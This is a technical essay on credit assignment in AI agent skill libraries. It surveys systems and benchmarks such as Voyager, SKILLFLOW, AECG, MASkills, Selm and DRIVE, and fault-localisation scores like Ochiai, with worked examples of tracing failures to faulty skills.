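GPT-4 can read the code of the skills in its prompt, so it could notice a fault in one. But the prompt has no instruction to look for faults, and GPT-4 must answer with a new function rather than a correction to an old one. It can replace an old skill only by giving the new function the same name. Voyager also searches for relevant skills again in every round, using the latest feedback, so a faulty skill may drop out of the prompt while GPT-4's code still calls it.

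The printed code of craftWoodenPlanks suggests how a fault could survive this process. Suppose GPT-4 writes a new function that calls craftWoodenPlanks, and the agent has no log:

1. craftWoodenPlanks gets a log but has no name for the planks. It sends the message "Crafting 4 undefined..." and fails.
2. GPT-4 reads the feedback and rewrites its own function.
3. Voyager runs the rewritten function in the same game, where the agent now has a log. craftWoodenPlanks works, and the task succeeds.

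The rewrite seems to have solved the problem, even if it changed nothing important. Voyager stores the new function, but craftWoodenPlanks is still faulty. This sequence follows from the code and the published algorithm, which doesn't reset the game between rounds. Wang and colleagues don't describe such a run.

GPT-4 might instead respond to the word "undefined" by having its new function collect a log before calling craftWoodenPlanks. This workaround would leave the fault in place for every other skill that calls craftWoodenPlanks.

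Software developers face a similar choice when a bug in someone else's package breaks their project. They can report the bug to the maintainers and wait for a new release, or add a workaround to their own code. Avoiding the wait is a good reason to choose the workaround. An agent that maintains its own library has less reason to do so, because it could repair the old skill immediately, provided it can identify the faulty skill and edit it.

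### When the agent gives up

If the task is still unsolved after four rounds, Voyager adds it to a list of failed tasks. When GPT-4 proposes the next task, its prompt includes this list under the heading "Failed tasks that are too hard", along with an instruction not to propose tasks that are too hard for the agent's current skills.

The list therefore explains every failure the same way. It can contain several kinds of task:

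- tasks that really are beyond the agent for now
- impossible tasks, such as crafting a copper sword, which doesn't exist in the game and which Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 sometimes proposed
- tasks that the agent could have done if an old skill had worked

In the invented example, after four independent failures there is a 97% chance that an old skill is faulty. If the agent gives up at that point and records only that the task was too hard, it discards its strongest evidence against its old skills. It may also avoid similar tasks afterwards, which are the most likely to expose the fault.

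Voyager can retry a failed task later, which helps if the agent has since learned a missing skill or has a log in its inventory. But a retry with the same faulty skill and the same starting conditions will probably fail again. A more useful record would also list the skills that each version called, the inputs, and the last error. The owner of the library could then test those skills directly, or look for a skill that many failed tasks used.

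### Whether agents repair their wrong skills

Voyager's prompt steers GPT-4 away from its old skills, so Voyager can't show how well models repair those skills when asked. *SKILLFLOW* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly, with a benchmark of 166 tasks in 20 families. Each family has eight or nine tasks that share a workflow, such as reconciling an old PDF with a current spreadsheet, and range from easy to hard.

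An agent starts each task family with an empty library. After each task, the model receives a record of the run and a description of what the benchmark's checker found missing or incorrect. It can then add, revise or delete skills before the next task. Its instructions are to look for wrong assumptions in its approach, and to trust the checker over the agent's own report if the two disagree.

Zhao and colleagues tested 11 models, each in an agent program suited to it. Six completed more tasks with an evolving library than without one, four completed fewer, and one completed the same number. Several changes were tiny:

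| Model | Without skills | With an evolving library | Tasks that used a stored skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 104 tasks | 118 tasks | 46% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92 tasks | 93 tasks | 67% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 87 tasks | 77 tasks | 85% |

GPT-5.3 Codex used its skills more often than any other model and also lost the most, so frequent use isn't a sign that a skill is sound.

Two of the study's findings bear on what to blame for a failure. Once a model stored a wrong skill, it often repeated the mistake on later tasks in the same family. Models also differed more in repairing bad skills than in writing them. Most could write some kind of skill after a task, but fewer could recognise that a stored skill was wrong, revise it, and do better on later tasks as a result.

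These findings rest partly on reading run records. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many skills were wrong or how many repairs succeeded, so we can't tell how much of GPT-5.3 Codex's loss came from bad skills. Later tasks in a family are also harder, so failures would increase towards the end even with a perfect library.

The skills also pass from one task to the next and don't call each other, so the study doesn't show how a fault spreads through composite skills. Some models still failed to benefit, even though repair was probably easier than it would be in a nested library. The models received feedback from an outside checker after every task, and several of the libraries contained only one or two skills per family, so few skills could have been at fault.

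Weaker models often added a new skill in response to experience instead of revising an existing one. The two Qwen models wrote more than five skills per family on average, compared with about one for Claude Opus 4.6. Adding a skill doesn't remove the old one, so the agent may still retrieve the faulty version. A small library isn't enough on its own, though, since GPT-5.3 Codex also averaged about one skill per family.

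Even a good repair can introduce a new fault. Zhao and colleagues show Claude Opus 4.6's revision of a skill for filling in spreadsheet formulas. The Python package openpyxl writes formulas into a spreadsheet without calculating their results, so a checker that reads the results finds empty cells. In the task that led to the revision, the agent tried to insert the results by editing the file several times, corrupted some formulas, and had to start again from the original workbook.

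The revised skill sensibly tells the agent to make all such edits in one pass, and it adds a script to calculate and insert the results. The script's comments list lookups, arithmetic and statistics among the formulas it handles, but its code handles only formulas that copy another cell, such as =B12. In a workbook with both copies and lookups, it would fill in the copies, report how many values it had inserted, and leave the lookups empty.

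This gap is an inference from the printed code, and Zhao and colleagues don't mention it when they present the revision. The instructions tell the agent to check afterwards that every formula has a value, which would probably expose the problem. An agent that skipped this check might see the script's success message and look for the fault in its own formulas.

### Editing a skill that may not be at fault

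An agent can also make the opposite mistake and blame an old skill for a failure it didn't cause. Hu and colleagues found a likely case. Their agent repeated a fixed set of tasks in each of four desktop programs. In GIMP, an image editor, it attempted 26 tasks in each of 35 rounds. After each round, a model reviewed up to five recent attempts at each task and could create, edit or delete a skill. The library stayed empty for the first five rounds.

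For the task of making an image's background transparent, the system created three related skills. One explains how to add an alpha channel, which stores an image's transparency. The system edited this skill repeatedly, but the agent completed the task in only 2 of the 35 rounds. Hu and colleagues use the term *revision churn* for this pattern, in which each failure prompts another edit but the edits don't lead to success.

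If a task keeps failing after edits to a skill, the failures don't identify the cause. The skill may have been wrong and none of the edits corrected it, or the skill may never have been the problem. A skill in this system is a set of written instructions. One model reads them and decides what to do, and another finds the right place on the screen to click. If either model can't carry out a step, better instructions may not help.

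Each failed edit to the code should make another edit of the same kind less likely to work. But the system looks at no more than five past attempts at a time, so it can undercount the failures. It also can't return to an earlier version automatically. A simple remedy would be to stop after a few failed edits, restore the version with the best record, and ask someone to check the rest of the system.

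Unnecessary edits can also affect other tasks. In GIMP, 43% of the agent's skill retrievals were of skills that came from a different task, so an edit prompted by the transparency task could change the instructions for a task that was already working. Hu and colleagues don't report whether this happened with the alpha-channel skill. Overall, the evolving library did seem to help in GIMP, where the average score was 80.2% once skills were available and 74.4% in a separate run without them. Each version ran only once, so some of that difference could be luck.

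### How accurately models name the step that caused a failure

An agent could ask a language model to read the record of a failed run and say what went wrong, instead of guessing from repeated attempts. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a benchmark called Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents on research questions, such as finding a fact on the web. Each run is labeled with the responsible agent and the step where it made the mistake.

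Zhang and colleagues call a wrong action in a failed run a *decisive error* if replacing it with a correct one, and letting the later steps adjust, would make the task succeed. If a run contains several decisive errors, they label the earliest one as the cause of the failure.

They gave models the records in three ways:

- *All at once*: the model reads the whole record and names an agent and a step.
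- *Step by step*: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to be a mistake.
- *Binary search*: the model decides which half of the record contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step remains.

The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% for identifying the exact step. Some methods did worse than random guessing. On runs by Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, no method identified the right step more than 8.77% of the time. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which reason at length before answering, weren't accurate enough to be useful either. Newer, much stronger models would probably score higher.

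Finding the cause of a failure is hard for people too. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total on the labels, or roughly 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers. They settled these by discussion, so some labels may still be wrong. They repeatedly had trouble telling whether an agent had failed to find information or the website didn't have it. The empty temperament fields in the dog-breed task raised the same question.

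A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids most of this disagreement by planting the errors. According to *ReCast* (2026), it starts from successful runs, inserts one controlled error into each, and keeps only the runs that then fail, so the cause is known in advance. Its 12,326 failed runs come from 15 agent systems and cover 18 types of error. Each is labeled with the responsible agent, the step and the error type. Because the benchmark discards any run that still succeeds, it can't measure how well models find faults that leave the final result looking correct. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

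Both benchmarks concern mistakes that an agent makes in a single run. A stored skill has two advantages for anyone looking for the cause. Its fault can recur, so the owner can pool evidence from many runs. If it is a code skill, the owner can also carry out the replacement that defines a decisive error. For a crash in build_report, that works like this:

1. Save the 20 records that get_record returned during the failed run.
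2. Compare them with the database and correct any that are wrong.
3. Run build_report again with the corrected records.

If the crash disappears, the fault in get_record was a decisive error. But making build_report skip bad records would also have prevented the crash, so the test doesn't prove that build_report couldn't be improved. The rule of naming the earliest error selects get_record, which is the better choice here because fixing it helps every skill that reads a record.

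### Looking inside a composite skill

A model can trace a failure only to steps that appear in the record of the run. If the record shows a single call to build_report followed by a crash, nothing in it connects the failure to get_record. At minimum, the library needs to log each call between skills, with its inputs and outputs.

*SkillTracer*, which is for agents that carry out long tasks on websites, stores each skill as a graph of smaller steps, with a condition that a program can check before the agent moves from one step to the next. When a task fails, the system uses these checks to find the step where progress stopped, then revises that step and keeps the parts that worked. It also combines evidence from the latest run with the skill's earlier history.

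In tests on long web tasks, SkillTracer improved the success rate by 17.7% on average over strong alternatives, and by up to 56.3% when the agent moved to a different type of website or task. These gains are for the complete system, so they don't show how often SkillTracer identified the right step. Some of the improvement could come from planning with a graph or from the checks.

SkillTracer, like a validator, can only find faults that break a stated condition. If get_record's empty field doesn't break any of these conditions, SkillTracer will attribute the failure to a later step.

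### Letting judges abstain

Blaming the wrong skill can do more harm than blaming none, since the agent may then edit a sound skill. *AECG* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for teams of agents that attributes a failure to a skill only when the evidence against that skill is fairly clear.

When a task fails, the system gathers the task, the final answer, the feedback from the environment, the steps of the run, and a list of the skills that the agents applied. It gives all of this to two language model judges, who work separately. Their instructions are to:

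1. Find the earliest step where the run left a correct path.
2. Compare the text of each applied skill with what the agent did at that point. A skill is responsible only if a specific part of it matches the behaviour that led to the failure.
3. Consider other explanations, such as an agent that ignored the skill, a poor plan, or a tool that broke.
4. Name at most one skill, or abstain if the evidence is incomplete or another explanation is stronger.

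The failure counts against a skill only if neither judge abstains, both name the same skill at the same level of the team's work, and their average confidence is at least 0.70. Otherwise the system keeps the record of the run but doesn't count the failure against any skill. The judges can choose only from the skills on the list, so they should abstain if the agent's new work was the cause.

A second judge is more useful when its mistakes differ from the first judge's. Suppose six skills were in use and one was at fault. Each judge names the right skill half the time, and otherwise picks one of the other five at random. If the judges' answers are independent, both name the right skill 25% of the time and both name the same wrong skill 5% of the time. They agree on 30% of failures, and are right in 83% of those cases. If they always give the same answer, they are right only half the time.

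In Tian and colleagues' system, both judges are language models that read the same evidence, so their mistakes probably overlap. Two different models might share fewer mistakes. The confidence threshold may not help much, because a model can be confident and wrong.

The list of applied skills can be wrong as well. Some agents report which skills they used. For the others, the system assumes that the agent applied every skill in its prompt, so the list of possible causes can include skills the agent never used.

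AECG scored highest in 11 of 12 combinations of agent system and benchmark, but Tian and colleagues don't report how often the judges named the right skill. They tested removing several other parts of the system but not the judges, so there is no direct evidence of how much abstaining helps.

Abstaining also makes bad skills look better than they are. AECG counts a success for the skills the agents applied, without asking the judges, but many failures count against no skill. Suppose a skill fails in half of its 100 uses and the judges assign only 30% of those failures to it. If every counted result has equal weight, its record shows 50 successes and 15 failures, a success rate of 77% instead of 50%. An owner who relies on such a record should also check how many unassigned failures each skill was involved in.

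## Keeping a separate score for each skill

Another way to find the weak skills in a library is to keep a running score for each one. The scores have to come from results, which usually measure a whole task. A finished report depends on get_record, summarise_record, build_report and whatever else the agent did, so the owner needs a rule for dividing the credit or blame among them.

Deciding which skill to blame for a failed task is a credit assignment problem. Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, described this problem as distributing credit for the success of a complex strategy among the many decisions behind it. In *Reinforcement and Reward*, a section of his later book *The Society of Mind*, he quotes the early AI researcher Allen Newell's rule that a program should reinforce the subgoals involved when it achieves a goal and inhibit them when it fails. Newell's reason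 was that a program can't learn enough from only the win or loss at the end of a game.

Under this rule, a crash in build_report correctly counts against get_record, but it counts just as much against summarise_record, which has no mistake of its own.

### Scoring each subtask by its own goal

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, has a more precise method for tasks made of smaller tasks. Thomas Dietterich's MAXQ, which he set out in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000), splits the value of a task among its subtasks. The value of a task is the total reward the program can expect from it. The basic formula is:

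Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

- i is the parent task, s is the current situation, and a is the subtask that the parent calls next.
- V(a, s) is the reward the program can expect while a runs.
- C(i, s, a) is the *completion value*, the reward it can expect between the end of a and the end of the parent task.
- Q(i, s, a) is the total.

If a has subtasks of its own, the same formula splits V(a, s) again, and so on down to basic actions.

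To apply this to build_report, suppose the owner gives one point each time get_record returns a complete record, and one point each time summarise_record accurately summarises the record it received. A report on 20 records can then earn 40 points. Suppose also that build_report carries on past an empty field. At the start of a report, the values are:

| Term | With the fault | After a repair |
|---|---|---|
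| V for get_record | 0.96 | 1 |
| C for summarise_record (writing the summary) | 1 | 1 |
| V for summarise_record | 1.96 | 2 |
| C for build_report (the other 19 records) | 37.24 | 38 |
| Q for build_report | 39.2 | 40 |

The report scores 0.8 points below the maximum, all from get_record, which loses 0.04 points on each of 20 calls.

This works only because get_record earns its own points. If the owner instead gave a single point for a finished report with no gaps, the expected reward at the start of the report would be 0.44, all of it in the completion value of build_report. The V terms for get_record and summarise_record would be zero. The formula would still hold, but it would no longer show which skill loses the points. MAXQ relies on a programmer to define the subgoals, and a library owner would likewise have to write a success measure for every skill, which is much the same work as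 writing a validator.

Even with good measures, the skill that best meets its own goal can be bad for the whole task. Suppose the owner scores summarise_record for short, accurate summaries, and the highest-scoring version leaves out the customer's region. If build_report sorts its entries by region, it then has to fetch all 20 records again. Reinforcement learning researchers call a set of subtasks *recursively optimal* if each one is the best it can be given the subtasks below it, which is a weaker condition than being the best overall.

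MAXQ offers a partial remedy. A program can use the learned values to choose a new basic action at every step instead of finishing the subtask it has started, which worked in Dietterich's experiments. An agent that runs flat skills could do something similar between calls.

A skill's score also goes out of date when a skill it calls changes. Suppose build_report crashes on any empty field and has succeeded in 22 of 50 runs. The owner repairs get_record, which build_report calls, and the next ten runs succeed. The score for build_report is now 32 out of 60, or 53%, which understates how well it works after the repair. The same problem affects a program that learns all its subtasks at once, because the parent task learns from results that keep changing as the subtasks improve. A library owner can keep scores current by logging the version of every skill used in each run and, when a skill changes,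 restarting the count for every skill that depends on it.

### How a simple tally keeps the faulty skill

Many libraries have no success measure for each skill, so the simplest score is a tally of how often a skill runs without an error. Suppose the owner removes any skill that falls below 50%. With 20 random records per report, the tally in the invented library would look like this:

| Skill | What counts as a failure | Success rate | Result |
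|---|---|---|---|
| build_report | a crash | 44% | removed |
| get_record | an error message | 100% | kept |
| get_record | an empty field that the database could fill | 96% | kept |

The owner removes build_report, whose only weakness is that it can't handle an empty field, and keeps the skill that causes the failures. The agent then writes another build_report, which will probably fail just as often.

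Adding a check on the output of get_record improves its score but doesn't change the decision. Raising the threshold to 97% would remove get_record, but also build_report and any other composite that crashes on the same gap. Each skill's threshold would need to depend on how many times its callers use it. For 95% of reports to be complete, get_record has to succeed on 0.95^(1/20), or about 99.7%, of its calls. It would take about 1,170 calls without a failure to be 95% confident that it does.

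Newell's rule has a different weakness when the owner turns it into a tally, because a skill's score then depends on the tasks it appears in. Suppose the agent writes 100 reports and completes 900 tasks that each look up one record, and a check notices every gap. get_record appears in 44 successful reports and 864 successful lookups, so it scores 91%. If the agent calls get_price once at the start of every report and never elsewhere, get_price scores 44% even though it is sound.

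### Asking what would have happened without the skill

*Counterfactual credit* compares the actual result with the result the agent would have got without a given skill. If removing get_price would not change whether the report was complete, get_price gets no credit or blame.

A skill's score depends on what the agent would do without it. If the agent can't write a report without get_record, the skill raises the success rate from 0% to 44% and gets a positive score despite its fault. If the agent would instead query the database itself and complete 90% of reports, the score is −46 points. The most useful comparison for finding faults is with a correct version of the skill, which the owner can imitate by supplying corrected records, as in the test for a decisive error.

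Changing one skill at a time can fail when skills interact. Suppose a particular report needs correct output from two faulty skills. Correcting either one leaves the report wrong, so each seems to make no difference. Correcting both makes it right. The *Shapley value*, from the theory of cooperative games, handles this by averaging a skill's effect over every combination of the others:

φ(t) = Σ [ |Z|! × (T − |Z| − 1)! / T! ] × [ f(Z ∪ {t}) − f(Z) ]

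Here t is the skill in question, T is the number of skills, Z is a set of |Z| other skills that the owner has corrected, and f(Z) is the result with those corrections. The sum covers every possible Z. With two skills, both weights are ½. Correcting one skill changes the result only if the other is already right, so each skill gets ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½ of the credit for the repair.

The number of combinations doubles with each skill, so five skills have 32 combinations and 20 have more than a million. For instruction skills, the owner also has to repeat each combination because the results vary. Twenty runs of each of the 32 combinations is 640 runs, which would use about 166 million tokens at GPT-5.2's rate with flat skills in SkillCraft.

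Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, estimate these values for the individual actions of a reinforcement learning agent with less computation. Their method samples one combination of actions, simulates the run with those actions replaced, and uses that single simulation to update the estimates for every action. The estimates approach the true values as the number of samples grows. By default, the method replaces an action with what the agent would typically do in that situation, so the credit reflects whether the agent's choice mattered.

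One of Li and colleagues' test problems separates ability from luck. The agent's first choice leads either to a branch where its last action determines whether it gets the reward or to one where a coin flip does. Their method gives the last action no credit when the coin flip produced the reward, which several earlier methods got wrong. A library that stores a skill after one lucky success makes the same mistake. Li and colleagues tested their method on small simulated problems, where rerunning an altered history is easy, but an agent that has sent an email or changed a live database can't safely rerun events this way.

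### Two ways to estimate credit by reading runs

A language model can estimate counterfactual credit without any reruns. *MASkills* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for teams of agents that each have their own library of instruction skills. After a run, a critic (GPT-5.1) reads the record and estimates what would have been different without each skill the agents used. It writes a comment on each skill, for example that the skill helped, was redundant or caused a failure. It also comments on results that no skill explains, which can prompt the system to write a new skill.

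MASkills combines the comments from a batch of runs and takes the previous batch into account, so one odd run has less influence on the edits. It can revise, merge, add or remove skills. It keeps an edit only if the team's score on separate test tasks doesn't fall by more than a small margin.

In Yao and colleagues' tests, teams of GPT-4o-mini agents scored 76.3 with MASkills on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The best alternative scored 69.2. They also removed parts of the system one at a time. The scores below are for questions about long conversations and for GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks:

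| Version | Long conversations | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| complete MASkills | 17.2 | 23.3 |
| without credit for each skill | 14.2 | 17.1 |
| without merging and removing skills | 13.9 | 13.0 |
| without testing edits and undoing bad ones | 6.6 | 13.5 |

Scoring skills separately helped, but testing each edit helped more. The models that did the tasks were also small, older ones.

The critic's comparison is only imagined, and it sees one run at a time. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?*, argue that this lets a harmful skill earn credit for successes that happened in spite of it. Their system, GRSE, runs each question four times with the same skills and compares the runs. It scores each run relative to its group:

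relative score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one run earns 1 and the other three earn 0, the successful run gets about 1.73 and the others get about −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every run gets zero.

In one example, a first agent searches a long conversation and a second agent answers from what the first one found. The second agent replies "not mentioned" in three of the four runs, which is reasonable given the evidence it received. The runs differ in the first agent's search, which finds the right passage only once, so the critic blames the first agent for the failure.

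The critic must also cite the steps behind its judgment and choose one of eight failure types, such as a defective skill, a skill the agent didn't follow, or a broken tool. Code checks that the cited steps exist and belong to the right agent. If the critic chooses a tool failure or isn't certain who was responsible, GRSE doesn't edit any skill. Evidence for a new skill counts once per question, even if several of the four runs showed the problem.

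To test the scores, Ma and colleagues gave each agent one helpful skill and two harmful or irrelevant ones, without telling the critic which was which. Both systems gave zero to an irrelevant skill about solving equations. These are the scores for the other five after one update:

| Planted skill | Real effect | GRSE | MASkills |
|---|---|---|---|
| read the lines around a search result | helpful | +0.18 | +0.03 |
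| search once and keep only the latest session | harmful | −0.12 | +0.07 |
| keep answers faithful to the evidence | helpful | +0.09 | +0.02 |
| always answer in a full sentence | harmful | −0.22 | −0.12 |
| answer only if the evidence has the exact words | harmful | −0.19 | +0.04 |

GRSE got the sign right for all five skills and MASkills for three. MASkills also raised its score for the exact-words skill over the next two rounds, while GRSE removed it. The team's final score was 66.9 with GRSE, about the same as with the helpful skills alone (66.7). It was 58.4 with MASkills, lower than at the start (60.6). This is one of the few tests of skill scores against a known answer, but Ma and colleagues ran each system only once and tested only five skills.

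GRSE had less of an advantage in the ordinary tests, which started from empty libraries. On HotpotQA with Qwen3.8-27B, GRSE scored 83.7, MASkills and a team with no skills both scored 80.6, and a single model that revised its own answers scored 84.1. MASkills beat GRSE on one of the four kinds of question about long conversations. When Ma and colleagues reduced GRSE to one run per question, its average score fell by only 0.8 points, so comparing runs may explain little of the gain. GRSE's agents used about 1.6 to 3 times as many tokens during training as those in MASkills.

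A fault like the one in get_record would be hard for GRSE to handle. Four runs of the same report would read the same 20 records, hit the same empty field and crash. All four would have a relative score of zero, with no successful run to compare against. GRSE still shows such groups to the critic, which could detect the empty field if it appears in the run's log.

*TalentRL* (2026) also uses matched runs, to train a model that chooses a strategy guiding which skills the agent retrieves. The final reward reflects both the chosen strategy and how well the agent carried it out, so TalentRL changes the strategy in otherwise matched runs and trains the model on the difference in reward.

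### Votes and average rewards in Selm

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, keep two scores for each skill in a single agent's library:

- *Confidence* goes up or down by one when a language model that has read a batch of runs votes for or against the skill.
- *Utility* is a moving average of the rewards from tasks for which the agent retrieved the skill. By default, each update gives 40% of the weight to the latest batch and 60% to the old score.

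When the agent needs a skill, Selm ranks the candidates with 40% weight on relevance to the task and 60% on utility. It removes a skill if its utility falls below 0.05 or the votes against it outweigh those for it, and blocks new skills from using the same name. Like MASkills, it tests each batch of edits on separate tasks.

The utility score has the same weakness as the tally based on Newell's rule, because each skill gets the same reward as the whole task. In a library of report tasks, get_record and build_report would both settle near 0.44, far above the threshold for removal. A skill's score also depends on how hard its tasks are. A faulty skill that the agent uses on easy tasks might have a utility of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.5, for a ranking score of 0.74. A sound skill for hard tasks, with a utility of 0.3 and a relevance of 0.9, would rank lower, at 0.54.

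Hu and colleagues print four skills from one of their libraries, and three of them have utilities of 0.43, 0.44 and 0.44. One of the three covers how to save output, another how to handle dates, and another how to match data between sheets. Their scores may be so close because the agent often retrieves several skills for the same task, and they all receive the same reward.

*SkillsVote* (2026) describes a way to make such scores more accurate. After a run, a model divides the work into subtasks and records which skills the agent actually used. It has a label for subtasks that succeeded after the agent viewed a skill but didn't use it. The model also has instructions to treat the final test result as evidence about the whole task, not about any single subtask.

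Selm's votes can be more specific than its utility score because the model reads what happened in the runs. Selm prioritizes runs whose reward differs most from the average utility of the skills they used, so a failed report that used three high-scoring skills would be among the first the model reads. This is a sensible use of the scores even when they can't identify the faulty skill.

Selm did better than the other methods in most of Hu and colleagues' tests. On SkillsBench, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 fully solved 50.7% of tasks with Selm, 48.2% with the best alternative and 31.5% without skills. In a test on spreadsheet tasks, removing the utility score lowered accuracy from 56.5% to 46.3%, and removing it only from the ranking lowered accuracy to 49.2%. The paper's text gives the loss as 2.9 points, but that is the difference between the two reduced versions. Removing the test for each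 batch of edits lowered accuracy the most, to 42.5%.

### Separating procedure errors from reasoning errors in DRIVE

Like MAXQ, *DRIVE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a system for agents that use websites, judges each part by its own goal. It keeps separate libraries for interaction skills and reasoning skills. Interaction skills are programs that carry out a procedure on a page, such as filling in a form. Reasoning skills are written advice about decisions, such as when to stop searching.

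DRIVE judges an interaction skill by its immediate effect. The skill fails if it can't find its target on the page, if the page doesn't change as expected, if it returns no result, or if the final page fails the skill's own check. DRIVE then repairs the part that failed, usually by changing how the skill locates a button or field. If repeated repairs don't work, DRIVE removes the skill.

Reasoning skills rarely have an effect that a program can check, so DRIVE uses the outcome of the whole task:

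utility = (successful uses + λ) / (all uses + 2λ)

The constant λ keeps a few results from having too much influence on the score. If λ is 1, for example, a skill with one success in one use scores 67%, not 100%. Liu and colleagues treat the score as weak evidence, because a task may fail for reasons unrelated to the skill. They use it mainly to find advice that seldom helps.

When a task fails, DRIVE asks a language model whether the agent could have succeeded by keeping its plan and changing only how it carried out the steps on the page. If so, the system writes a new interaction skill; otherwise, it writes a reasoning skill. On 81 failed runs, the model agreed with human reviewers 69.1% of the time, while always answering "reasoning error" would have matched them 58% of the time. The model often mistook page problems for bad reasoning when an unexpected pop-up led the agent to try increasingly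 strange actions.

Liu and colleagues also measured how much these verdicts matter, using 150 tasks:

| Who sorted the failures | Success rate |
|---|---|
| human reviewers | 54.0% |
| the language model | 49.3% |
| random choice | 46.7% |
| no skills from failures | 46.0% |
| the model's verdicts, reversed | 44.7% |

The order fits the idea that sorting failures correctly helps. But the model beat having no skills from failures by only five tasks, which could be luck. In the main test, the complete system succeeded on 52.8% of tasks, compared with 45.5% for the same agent without skills.

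DRIVE's checks on a skill's immediate effects are better evidence about the skill than the task's outcome is, but get_record would pass those checks. If the report then failed, any reasoning skill the agent had used would get the blame.

### Passing blame down to the skill a composite calls

MASkills, GRSE, Selm and DRIVE don't pass blame from a composite skill to the skills it calls. MASkills logs which skill an agent used at each step, but not whether one skill called another. Selm gives every retrieved skill the same reward. DRIVE builds its interaction skills from basic operations on a page. GRSE comes closest, since it can move blame from the agent that gave the wrong answer to the agent that supplied the evidence. But it does this by reading the messages between agents, and calls inside a code skill wouldn't appear there.

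When a task fails, Programmatic Skill Networks follows the record of calls from the failed skill to the skills it used, and it can revise any of them. *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* reports that the system changed more than one skill in 56.9% of the failures that led to repairs with GPT-5-mini, and in 80.8% with Qwen3-Coder-Next. In those cases, it changed an average of 2.7 and 5.0 skills respectively.

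These figures show how far the repairs spread, but not how many of the revised skills were faulty. If one bad primitive caused a failure and the system revised five skills, at least some of the other four edits were probably unnecessary. But several skills on the same path may have needed repair.

A library owner who has validators could pass blame down with a simple rule. When a composite fails, look at the outputs of the skills it called and charge the failure to the lowest one whose output broke its check. If every output passed, charge the composite. Applied to 100 reports, the rule changes the scores in this way:

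| Skill | Ordinary tally | Failures charged under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| get_record | 96% success | 56 failed reports |
| summarise_record | 100% success | 0 |
| build_report | 44% success | 0 |

Ranking skills by the number of failed tasks they caused puts get_record at the top, even though it works on 96% of its calls. The owner should still keep the ordinary tally for build_report, because a 56% crash rate suggests it needs to handle missing data. The rule also depends on the validators. If get_record returned a plausible but wrong price and its validator checked only for empty fields, the rule would count the failure against build_report again.

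## Finding the faulty skill by comparing many runs

Blaming a failure on the lowest skill whose output failed its check works only if the skills have validators. A library without them may still have a log of which skills each run called and whether the run succeeded. Such a log is enough for *spectrum-based fault localisation*, a method programmers use to find bugs. It scores each part of a program by comparing failed and successful runs. Parts that run often in failures and rarely in successes score highest.

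### Scoring six runs

Suppose the agent completes six tasks and writes a new composite skill for each. The only fault is in get_record. Runs 1, 2 and 6 each read a batch of records that includes an affected one, while run 4 reads a single unaffected record.

| Run | New composite | Existing skills it calls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | get_record, get_price | fails |
| 2 | B | get_record, write_table | fails |
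| 3 | C | get_price, write_table | passes |
| 4 | D | get_record | passes |
| 5 | E | get_price | passes |
| 6 | F | get_record, write_table | fails |

One of the most widely studied scores is Ochiai. *FDG* (2021), a paper on measuring how much a test case helps to locate a fault, gives the formula:

score = e_f / √((e_f + n_f) × (e_f + e_p))

- e_f is the number of failed runs that called the skill.
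- n_f is the number of failed runs that didn't call it.
- e_p is the number of successful runs that called it.

A skill scores close to 1 only if it appears in most of the failures and in few of the successes. All three failed runs called get_record, and so did one successful run, so its score is 3 / √(3 × 4), or 0.87. The table shows how the scores develop as the runs accumulate:

| Skill | After run 1 | After run 2 | After run 4 | After run 6 |
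|---|---|---|---|---|
| get_record | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| write_table | not yet called | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| composite A | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| get_price | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Composites B and F also end with scores of 0.58, and the three that passed each score 0. These scores give an order in which to check the skills, not the probability that each one is wrong.

After run 1 alone, the new code and both of the skills it called have the same score, so the agent has to rely on its general expectation that new code is more often wrong. The second failure separates them, because composite B is new but get_record is the same skill as before. Each composite here appears in only one run, so it can't account for failures in the others. The more often agents reuse a skill, the more evidence there is about it.

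The ranking also depends on the formula. Another common score, Tarantula, divides the share of failed runs that called a skill by the sum of that share and the share of successful runs that called it. It gives get_record 0.75 and composites A, B and F 1.00 each, because no successful run called those composites. An agent using Tarantula would therefore go back to suspecting its newest code. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016), a survey, explains that Ochiai differs by taking into account the failed runs in which a part is absent, and reports that Ochiai did better than other scores in experiments.

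### Where the scores mislead

Suppose all six runs also call log_in, a skill that connects to the database. It scores 3 / √(3 × 6), or 0.71, whether or not it is at fault, which puts it above write_table. For any skill that every run calls, the score is just the square root of the share of runs that fail, so it contains no information about the skill itself.

Two skills that always run together get the same score. If get_record runs only when summarise_record calls it, and summarise_record always calls it, ordinary runs will never separate them. *Doric* (2018), a paper on the foundations of these methods, notes that the methods need a separate rule for breaking ties. A rule such as "newest first" would order the tied skills without adding evidence about which is faulty. Such ties are likely in nested libraries, where a primitive may have only one caller.

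Ochiai can also rank a rare fault too low. In the earlier example, the agent writes 100 reports and does 900 single-record lookups, and a check detects every gap. On average, 56 reports and 36 lookups fail. All 1,000 tasks call get_record, so its score is 92 / √(92 × 1,000), or 0.30. build_report and get_price run only in reports, so each scores 56 / √(92 × 100), or 0.58. The faulty skill, get_record, ranks below both, partly because the method counts a lookup that calls it once the same as a report that calls it 20 times.

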